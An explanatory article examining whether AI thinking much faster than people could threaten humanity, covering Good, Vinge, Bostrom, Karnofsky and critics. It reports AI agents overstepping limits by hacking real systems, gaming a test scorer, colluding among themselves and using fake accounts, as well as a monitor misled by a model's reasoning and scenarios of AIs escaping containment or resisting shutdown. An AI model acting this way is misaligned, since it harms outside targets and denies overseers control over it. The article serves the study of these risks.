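# Could a faster-thinking non-human intelligence threaten humanity as a whole?

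## The argument and where it came from

The speed argument is one of several reasons that writers on catastrophic risk give for fearing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In its simplest form, the argument is that a computer may one day think as well as a person and many times faster. People would then be too slow to follow what it did, let alone stop it, and a capable machine that nobody can stop is a danger to everyone.

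The "non-human intelligence" here is AI, meaning software that does work for which people use their minds. It does not need a body, and the argument does not depend on whether it is conscious. Animals and visitors from another planet would also be non-human intelligences, but the people who worry about speed worry about machines. They fear a danger to humanity as a whole, which could be extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent loss of control over its own future, but not an accident that killed thousands.

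### Four premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

- The speed premise: AI could think at least as well as people and many times faster.
- The results premise: faster thinking produces results in the world at a comparably faster rate.
- The oversight premise: people could not notice, understand and correct what such AI does in time.
- The threat premise: AI that escaped correction would endanger humanity as a whole.

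The conclusion is that a faster-thinking AI could be a collective threat, and it needs every one of the four.

If the speed premise is false, AI works at roughly the pace of a human colleague, and any trouble it causes does not come from speed. This premise requires breadth as well as speed, since a pocket calculator beats anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. If only the results premise is false, an AI might do a year's thinking about a new drug in a morning but still wait months for the clinical trial to end, while its overseers read its notes. If the oversight premise is false, the AI is fast and effective, but people still catch its mistakes, perhaps with the help of other fast machines. If the threat premise is false, AI escapes human correction, but the result is a nuisance, a local disaster, or conceivably an improvement.

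Refuting a premise defeats this argument but does not show that AI is safe. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists "loss of control via speed" as one of its ten, and most of the others do not depend on speed. In its version, advances in AI bring very rapid change, but people need time to make choices that are better than random; events could become so fast that human choice hardly matters, and a future that humans are not choosing is likely to be bad for them. That version starts with the pace of events, whereas the four premises start with the pace of thought, so this argument also needs a reason to think that faster thought would speed up events.

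### What "faster" means

The speed factor, *k*, is how many times faster a system does the same thinking than a person would. At *k* = 100, the system does 100 hours of human thinking in one hour. This is different from the amount of work the system produces.

A typist who works a hundred times as fast as an ordinary one has the same throughput as an office of a hundred ordinary typists. Throughput is the total work a system completes per unit of time, including work done in parallel. If one ordinary typist would need 100 hours to copy a 1,000-page manuscript, the fast typist can copy it in an hour. The office can too, if each person takes ten pages.

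If they had to write a novel instead of copying one, and composing a page took as long as copying it, the fast typist would still need an hour. The office would need 100 hours, because nobody could start a page before reading the previous one, so only one person could work at a time. The office lacks serial speed, which is how fast a system completes steps that must follow one another. The speed factor measures serial speed.

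*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, gives a smaller example of the same thing. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

Descriptions of future AI often combine many copies with high speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, imagines millions of copies of a single model, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at *k* = 10 would together do ten million hours of human thinking every hour. But they would still need an hour to complete a chain of reasoning that would take one person ten hours and can't be split up.

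### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

The argument is usually traced to the statistician I. J. Good, though he did not mean it as a warning. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the later worry about AI concerns whether that condition would be met.

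Speed plays a modest part in the paper. Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a vast number of things at once. He did not think that components a million times faster would make a mind a million times faster. He thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, which it did not. His prediction that it would use vast artificial neural circuitry looks rather good now that neural networks underlie all the leading AI systems.

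The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023, but Vinge also gave a wider range, which has not yet ended. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

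Vinge's reasoning was largely about speed. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out on living animals, generation after generation. People can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials much faster still would make the world as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals, possibly in a runaway that nobody could hope to control. Vinge thought Good's docile machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and suspected it might not be the scariest.

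He also did not believe that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoners is about half a minute for the masters. The example contains most of the speed argument, and it depends on both the speed premise and the oversight premise. It leaves out the delay while the masters read the advice at their own pace. Two minutes of reading would mean nearly four years of waiting for the prisoners.

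Speed was not Vinge's main fear. He called a mind that was merely fast "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone would bring new kinds of insight. As an illustration, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight.

In his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. He used the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general fields.

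A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a working simulation of a brain on a computer. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage, in which an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep, which is enough time for a thesis.

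A collective superintelligence consists of a great many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of the idea. Bostrom illustrated a strong version with an imaginary planet called MegaEarth, which has our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

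A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees would not develop a theory of gravity even if they had more time or there were more of them. Some elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, but they have no complex language and make few plans.

*Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. Speed helps most with long sequences of dependent steps, like the novel in the typing example, and greater numbers help most with work that can be divided. Bostrom thought quality would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", because there may be problems that no amount of time or number of workers could solve. His earlier short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which has the same title as the later book,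 called faster processing the most obvious advantage of machines and added that better designs and learning methods might matter even more. But he argued in 2014 that each form could eventually build the other two, since a mind that was only fast could use its extra time to work out how to become smart.

The speed argument concerns speed superintelligence, so a fair test of it holds Bostrom's other two forms fixed. This is hard because hardly anyone who fears AI today fears speed alone. Amodei's "powerful AI" combines all three forms, since it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, exists in millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. If such a system got out of control, it would be difficult to say how much *k* had contributed.

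### Fast thinking and fast progress

A second, more common confusion is that "AI is fast" can mean either that an AI thinks fast or that AI improves fast. The extreme case of fast improvement is called a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from about the human level to far beyond it in a short time, perhaps days or weeks. A takeoff is measured in calendar time, whereas thinking speed is measured relative to a person's. Bostrom treated the two in separate chapters, and *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the later one, describes that chapter's subject as how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent.

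Fast thinking and steady improvement can each happen without the other. An AI could think at *k* = 1,000 and get no smarter for twenty years if the next improvement were hard to find. An AI that thought at a human pace could improve every month if its developers kept adding chips and data.

Much of what people write about speed concerns the pace of progress rather than how fast an AI thinks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask what would follow if AI packed a century of development into a decade. Critics also focus on progress. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects to the idea that a single missing insight could carry AI from below the human level to far above it. That objection may well be right, but it does not address the possibility of a very fast AI of ordinary ability.

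AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) is more careful. It separates AI that acts faster than the people it replaces from three kinds of fast change: in AI itself, in other technologies such as weapons, and in society. But the only writer it quotes in support, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, was worried that little calendar time might pass between the first serious warning signs and highly capable AI. That worry is about the pace of AI progress, and would be just as pressing if the AI thought slowly. Another AI Impacts page, *Request for AI risk quotes*, asks for help because the project's researchers were "struggling to find proponents" of the view that things that might otherwise go well will go badly because they happen so fast.

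Fast progress does bear on the speed argument when it is presented as a result of fast thinking. If AI does AI research, and thinking is the main limit on that research, then a higher *k* brings better AI sooner, and the better AI may have a higher *k* still. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a feedback loop of this kind, which is a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most of the work of developing AI to AI, and she expects faster progress and less human oversight as a result. But the loop depends on the results premise. If experiments or chip supplies set the pace of research, quicker thinking will speed it up by much less than *k*.

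MIRI now presses the case hardest. Its researchers see no reason for AI's speed advantage to disappear once AI can do everything the smartest people can, and they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Amodei also treats AI's speed as part of a serious danger, but he denies that doom is inevitable and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. The best-known doubters are Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who object in *AI as Normal Technology* to treating AI as something like a separate species. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

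## What would make AI a threat to all of humanity

Even if the first three premises are true, and an AI thinks far faster than people, gets results at a matching pace and acts before anyone can correct it, the threat premise could still be false. Many things escape human control without endangering humanity. For example, Australia lost control of its rabbits in the nineteenth century, and they did extensive damage, but only within Australia.

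### Three outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often lump together. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Unrecoverable collapse means that people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people are still numerous and prosperous. A collective threat is a danger of at least one of these outcomes.

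A disaster could be worse than any in history and still not meet this standard. If a catastrophe killed seven billion people, more than a billion would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 1800. That would be an unrecoverable collapse only if the survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse might last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that a recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technology. The deaths would matter no less, but showing that AI could cause a terrible disaster is not enough to show that it could cause extinction or a permanent collapse.

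They also divide the probability of ending up in one of the three outcomes into two parts. In slightly simplified notation:

P(outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(outcome without a catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means a civilisation-scale disaster in which AI plays a part, and *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes after such a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula. As an illustration, if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% and *Q* were 95%, the first part would come to 0.5%. *Q* could be lower for AI than for an asteroid, because an AI might still be operating while the survivors tried to rebuild.

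The second part covers disempowerment without a disaster. People and institutions might hand more and more decisions to AI systems that decide better or more cheaply. Each handover could be reasonable, but people could end up unable to take the decisions back. Delegation is harmless as long as people can still change the arrangement, as they can when passengers who cannot fly a plane rely on a pilot.

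### What an AI needs besides speed

A system that thought a million times faster than a person, but ran on one isolated computer and only answered a mathematician's questions, might transform mathematics. To threaten humanity, it would need several things that speed does not automatically bring.

To threaten all of humanity, an AI would need aims that conflict with human interests, but it would not need to be hostile. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* sets out the standard argument that a system can be extremely good at achieving its ends even when those ends are disastrous for people. An AI with an ordinary task might also do it better if it gained more computing power or made sure that nobody switched it off. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that possibility but stress how conditional it is. Mathematical results show that the best strategy in particular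 models of decision-making tends to involve gaining power or keeping options open, but they do not show that trained AI systems will behave that way. Speed has no direct bearing on whether an AI has harmful aims or seeks power, though a faster system would reach the consequences of its aims sooner, whether good or bad.

It would also need access to the world outside the computer, through money, networks, machines or people who act on its advice. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a system that can read a database but has no permission to write to it. However capable the system is, it cannot change the database directly. Access matters more when the system can take many steps in a row without anyone approving each one. Speed helps a fair amount with writing software, finding security flaws and trading shares, because these are mostly thinking. It helps much less with building a power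 station or running experiments limited by the pace of chemistry or biology.

Taking on all of humanity would be a lot of work, so many AI systems would probably have to act together, or one would have to do the work of many. Speed can partly make up for a lack of allies. At *k* = 1,000, a single system does nearly three years of thinking in a day, without having to persuade or trust anyone. But people might find that one system and switch it off.

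Human defences would also have to fail, along with any recovery. Speed plausibly matters most here, because a fast system might finish what it was doing before the people responsible could meet, or produce more work than human reviewers could read. But speed is little use against precautions already in place, such as keeping the system disconnected from the network, or against a recovery that would take decades and involve survivors scattered across the world.

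Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating such a list as a set of conditions that every disaster must meet. A person with terrible aims could do great harm with an AI that had no such aims, and companies racing one another could remove the safeguards themselves, without an AI attacking those safeguards.

### Numbers instead of speed

An AI that had everything on this list might not need to be fast. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the clearest case for this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

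He deliberately leaves out the AIs' motives. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win.

His calculation rests on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He uses round figures based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that human-level AI arrives in about 2036. Training the first such system takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and running one copy at the level of a human worker takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. So the computing that went into training could instead run the finished system for:

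10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population of about five billion. He regards it as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

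The copies in this calculation think at human speed. Three million copies at *k* = 100 would do the same total amount of thinking in the same year, and would cost the same if the cost of running a copy rose in proportion to its speed. The calculation therefore measures total thinking, regardless of whether it comes from faster copies or more of them.

The total depends heavily on the inputs. If a human-level system needed a thousand times more computing power to run than Karnofsky assumes, the same calculation would give 300,000 copies, about the workforce of one very large company. He chose figures to fit a fairly early arrival of human-level AI, and says that Cotra's central estimates would give more copies. But both sets of figures are estimates for a machine that did not exist when he wrote.

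Sienicki and Sienicki object to counting copies because copies also need electricity, tools, local knowledge and permission to act. They may coordinate badly, and because they come from the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Three hundred million copies of one engineer would have few of the skills of nurses or diplomats, and there would be little disagreement among them. This is a good reason not to treat the 300 million as a population, but the copies could still do a lot of engineering.

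Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to keep running even if people tried to turn off their servers. They might recruit human allies to rent property and computers for them, or keep appearing to work for a company while using its machines for something else. If AIs already operated a government's drones, they might be able to defend territory or strike a deal with that government. He thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because a single AI that escaped could copy itself onto any computers it could rent or break into. He expects some warning signs, but notes that in civil wars and revolutions people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

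He offers a comparison to anyone who doubts that software could be so dangerous. If a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet, people on Earth would be right to worry. The comparison is fair in part, but the AIs would at first depend on our power stations, whereas people on another planet would have their own.

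If Karnofsky is even roughly right, the threat does not require great speed. Sauchelli similarly notes that AI systems well short of superintelligence might still be an existential risk. Even if AI could never think faster than people, humanity would not be safe from 300 million hostile copies thinking at an ordinary pace. People would have more time, however, because a conspiracy at *k* = 1 has to plan at the same pace as the police.

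### Where would the motive come from?

Karnofsky's supposition leaves out why an AI would want to harm anybody, which is the step many critics find hardest to believe. Being fast does not make something hostile, though people naturally imagine a superior mind as a conqueror.

An AI that pursued a narrow task and ignored everything else could do damage without meaning to, as a builder destroys an ants' nest while digging foundations. Karnofsky thinks anyone building an AI that could end civilisation if it tried should have to explain why it would *not* be dangerous, because people do not normally keep such things around. That is a sensible rule for builders, but it does not show how likely such an AI is to attack.

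Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some small-scale evidence about AI motives. It examines four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems without authorisation. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents comprised seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

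In July, when Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents, it described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it instead blamed the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and for recklessness, meaning that they were willing to do harm to finish the task. Anthropic also regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

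The three models it studied in depth behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5, the worst of them, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it kept going in most replays, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

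Anthropic found no sign that the AIs had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI secretly wants to overthrow humanity, and stronger evidence that an AI can do real damage without that goal. Anthropic was judging its own products, which is a reason for caution, though much of what it published is unflattering. It has also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the same incidents.

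In a separate incident that looks worse, the same model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's findings about the other four incidents do not cover this one. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested.

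Speed does not seem to have been the problem in Anthropic's four incidents. A run of 10 hours or more leaves plenty of time for a person to step in, if someone is watching and knows the system is online.

### Would the AIs act together?

Karnofsky's argument also requires the AIs to be on the same side. Different companies and governments will have their own AIs, with different training and instructions. Some of those AIs might defend people, and they could be just as fast as the attackers, in which case the attackers would have no speed advantage over them.

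Cold Takes argues that a balance of power among the AIs' owners will not help if the AIs collectively have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate. That is true, but whether they would coordinate is the point in dispute. AIs' goals could differ from one another's as well as from ours, which could make coordination difficult, as it long has in human alliances.

The best evidence so far comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) on a hacking test. Its engineers meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 went on to take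 part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents had a narrow aim. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of bounds and unethical but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Some even risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer.

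So AIs can cooperate without permission and on a large scale, even when it somewhat disadvantages them, which many people would have doubted a few years earlier. But about 95% of these agents were copies of one research model, and they shared a problem that cooperation could solve. An alliance of AIs from rival companies against humanity would be a much bigger step. The agents also had trouble working together. They accidentally impersonated one another, ignored one another's requests to wait and complained when somebody changed their files. Most of them stopped running within days, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest.

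The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they had AI agents analyse most of it. They warn that the agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

An AI that guards people against other AIs can fail without conspiring with them, by accepting what they write as true. Anthropic tested whether its automated monitors would have caught its own incidents. Its newest blocking monitors reliably caught them. But another monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the whole exercise as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

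### Killing everyone takes physical means

Thinking alone does not kill people, and some critics argue that AI lacks the means to do so. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, made the fullest version of this argument in the magazine *Noema*. They wrote after hundreds of experts had signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

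They write that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. Greater intelligence is not the deciding factor. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped to cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

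They then argue that AI cannot currently do any of the three. It does not compete with people for resources, because people supply it with electricity, chips and buildings. It cannot hunt people unless somebody gives it control of weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build and how they power them. To do without people, an AI would need fully automated mines, ships, chip factories and power stations, and the logistics connecting them. They expect this to take a long time, since robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think people could intervene at each major step. Until then, a superintelligent AI would presumably understand that it needed people and try to keep them alive.

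Richards and colleagues claim that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is too unlikely to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They do not call extinction impossible, and they accept that flawed AI could contribute to millions of deaths.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a partly similar view by looking at particular weapons. One of them, Michael Vermeer, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be harder than people suppose. The team's 2025 report, quoted in The Sociable, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate). It concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of these cases unless someone was seeking it. It did treat geoengineering as a true extinction threat, but found it unclear how AI would help. If this is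 right, motive matters much more for extinction than for lesser disasters, because an AI could cause a catastrophe through carelessness but would have to hunt down the last survivors on purpose.

AI's dependence on people is a strong argument against the risk of sudden extinction, since an AI that killed everyone next week would soon run out of electricity. It is a much weaker argument against the risk of disempowerment. Needing people would give an AI a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge, just as farmers depend on their cattle but still control them.

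The checkpoints also protect people only if people stop at them. They might not stop, because each step towards an automated economy will be profitable for somebody, and an AI that was waiting for a chance to act against people would look much like one that was working well. Karnofsky adds that AIs without bodies could use human allies, or operate robots and military equipment from a distance. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI could manipulate people into doing its physical work, and they suggest dealing with this as society deals with fraud, through education and better software. That seems reasonable for the frauds of 2023, but it may not work against an AI much better at persuasion than any fraudster.

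The Existential Risk Observatory, which raises awareness of such dangers, makes a different reply in its response to RAND. It argues that once humanity has lost control, the AI need not hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. The AI could also get some people to use violence against others, as rulers have done in many genocides. On this view, thinking fast might help an AI win control, but speed would matter much less afterwards, and the automated mines and factories could take a century to build.

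### Who counts as "us"?

There has never been a single human side, although the whole argument is framed as humanity against AI. For example, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, which Brookings quotes, raised the question of whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But governments and companies compete, and many of them would welcome a powerful AI as a weapon against the others. Karnofsky's AIs could exploit this rivalry, since one of the routes he describes for them is recruiting human allies.

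Human disunity makes some disasters more likely, since rivals find it hard to agree on when to stop. It also changes what the disaster might be. If one government used obedient, very fast AI to rule everyone else permanently, most people would lose their influence, while a few would gain a great deal. It is unclear whether this would count as permanent disempowerment, because Sienicki and Sienicki define that outcome by humanity's influence as a whole and acknowledge that their measure leaves unresolved how influence is shared among people.

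Sauchelli asks whether some AIs could be among "us". If people are essentially biological organisms, as one family of philosophical theories holds, then an AI is not one of us, and we would be extinct in a world containing only AIs. On the rival view, people are essentially minds, and what matters is whether a suitable kind of mind continues. Several writers on existential risk already use "humanity" to include our distant descendants, even if they belong to a new species. Sauchelli says the difficulty is finding a definition broad enough to include those descendants but narrow enough to exclude the dangerous AIs.

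Whether an AI could count as part of humanity is not a pressing question for most AI, because few people would accept a chatbot as their successor. The question is harder for Bostrom's example of speed superintelligence, a working simulation of a human brain. If people are minds, a faithful simulation of someone's brain might well be one of us, even if it ran 10,000 times faster than other people's brains. If people are organisms, the simulation would be a machine with that person's memories, and a world populated only by such machines would have no humans left.

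## The "digital divide" and other pictures of a speed gap

A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person is hard to imagine, so people who discuss the speed argument often use analogies. One borrows the phrase "digital divide" from social policy.

The digital divide usually means the gap between people who have computers and internet access, and know how to use them, and people who do not. In 1995 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, surveyed which groups of Americans were online and sorted them into "haves" and "have-nots". President Clinton used the phrase in his 2000 State of the Union address, and people now also apply it to gaps between countries. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet, up from 6.1 billion a year earlier, and that 2 billion are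 still offline. Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives ITU's figures as 93% of people online in high-income countries and only 32% in low-income countries.

Journalists who apply the phrase "digital divide" to AI usually still mean a gap between people. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) contrasts Americans who use AI to start companies and write software with the majority, who use it for better search and faster email.

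In the speed argument, the divide would separate fast digital minds from slow biological ones. A billionaire in California and a farmer in Chad are far apart on the ordinary divide, but they would be on the same side of this one because their brains run at about the same speed.

### What carries over and what does not

The ordinary digital divide tends to grow by itself. Someone who gets online early can learn a skill there, find a better job and buy a better computer. A fast mind could likewise use its extra thinking time to get further ahead. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, calls this "speed inequality". Where the fastest competitor takes most of the winnings, those who cannot afford faster systems fall further behind, and newcomers cannot enter without buying speed. His example is share trading, where delays shrank from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds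 by 2010, too fast for human traders to compete.

Institutions also adapt to the side with the advantage. Once banks and employers moved their services online, being offline became a handicap even for people who had never wanted the internet. Sandberg describes a similar pressure from speed. The slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, so fast systems have a reason to deal mostly with one another and keep their contact with humans short. They could do this without any hostility, just as office workers already do with colleagues who take a week to answer email.

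The digital divide analogy fails when it comes to the remedy, because equipment can close a gap in internet access but not one in thinking speed. A government can connect a village to the internet by laying a cable, but giving the villagers a fast AI does not make their neurons any faster. Counting connections can make even the ordinary divide look easier to close than it is, because each new technology tends to reopen it. A five-gigabyte download that takes about 8 minutes in Taiwan might take 30 hours in Yemen, or 225 times as long. Yemen could still, in principle, install the same equipment as Taiwan.

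The writer Venkatesh Rao is more hopeful about access. He describes AI as "Artificial Time", which people can attach to their own minds. Training a model takes enormous computers, but the finished model often runs on cheap ones, so people can borrow the results of far more experience than fits into a human life. He gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who grew up playing against chess programs and beat the much older Viswanathan Anand in 2013. Rao suggests that Carlsen was about 200 years old in chess experience, though he admits he made up the number.

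Borrowed experience can narrow the gap in what people know, but it does much less to speed up their thinking. Carlsen still has to work out his moves at the pace of a human brain, and Rao himself notes that games between people and machines are no longer fun. He also expects that organisations will have to be completely redesigned around AI, because running it at the pace of human institutions would waste much of its value. If that is right, access to AI could make people better informed but still leave them unable to keep up with it.

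The word "divide" also doesn't convey the speed argument's concern that the fast side itself could endanger the slow side. People without the internet may miss out on jobs, medical advice and schooling, but other people's internet connections don't endanger them.

### How much thinking fits into a day

The table gives a more exact picture by multiplying clock time by each speed factor. The result is experienced time, meaning the amount of human-equivalent thinking that fits into that clock time, whether or not the machine has any experiences.

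| Speed factor (*k*) | Thinking done in one day | Clock time for a year of thinking | Thinking done in a ten-second pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 37 days | under 2 minutes |
| 100 | 100 days | 3.7 days | 17 minutes |
| 200 | 200 days | 44 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 53 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 31.5 seconds | nearly 4 months |
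| 10,000,000 | 27,000 years | 3.2 seconds | 3.2 years |

Even the modest factors near the top would matter in a contest. At *k* = 100, it would be roughly like a contest between two companies, one of which opens only four days a year. Few people would expect the slower company to win, even if it had excellent staff and a very secure meeting room.

At *k* = 1,000, an AI talking to someone could spend hours on every reply, considering each sentence from several angles and looking up the facts, and the person would notice only a brief pause. At *k* = 1,000,000, if the people in charge of the AI slept for eight hours, it would have about 900 years to think.

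These conversions make waiting sound worse than it needs to be. A person locked in a room for 900 years would go mad, but a program can work on something else or stop running until the reply arrives. The conversions also apply only to thinking. *The Great Bifurcation of Time* separates "computational time" from "biological time" and cites the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's remark that nobody can speed up a common cold. At *k* = 10,000, a week-long cold would span about 190 years of thinking but still take a week to clear up.

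Very fast minds would also find communication with one another slow. Sandberg notes that signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so a message from London to New York takes at least 27 milliseconds. For minds running ten million times faster than ours, that is three days of thinking, about as long as we might wait for a letter. "The fast side" might therefore resemble many distant towns more than one civilisation.

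### Commuters in slow motion

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, prefers to illustrate the speed gap with a film. He had argued for about twelve years that AI could destroy humanity, and people kept asking him for a story of how it would happen. When he gave them one, they thought of a way to prevent that particular disaster and stopped worrying until he told them another. He therefore settled on a more general point, that humans are extremely slow.

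The film is part of *Stainless*, a series by the artist Adam Magyar that shows people on station platforms in extreme slow motion. Critch tells people that digital minds might eventually run ten million times faster than human ones, a figure he gets by comparing transistors with brain cells. He then stops talking for about half a minute while they watch. Afterwards he asks them to imagine AI making decisions all over the world for a year, which at that speed would be ten million years for the AI. He says that people would be standing around like plants or rocks all that time, that human civilisation shows little regard for plants, and that somebody might find a use for the carbon in people's bodies.

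Critch estimated that he had tried this on about 30 people and had shown the film to about half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after the comparison with plants, and those who saw the film seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas of how things could go wrong. In this informal trial, he held the conversations and judged the reactions himself. The results are some evidence that the film gets people thinking, but not that they reach the right conclusions, since a misleading picture can be just as thought-provoking.

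The film is also much less slow than the gap it is meant to illustrate. Critch thought it was slowed about 100 times, but a commenter worked out a lower figure. According to PRI (2015), an American public radio organisation, Magyar filmed at 1,300 frames per second. The online version appears to play at 50 frames per second, so the slowdown is:

1,300 ÷ 50 = 26 times

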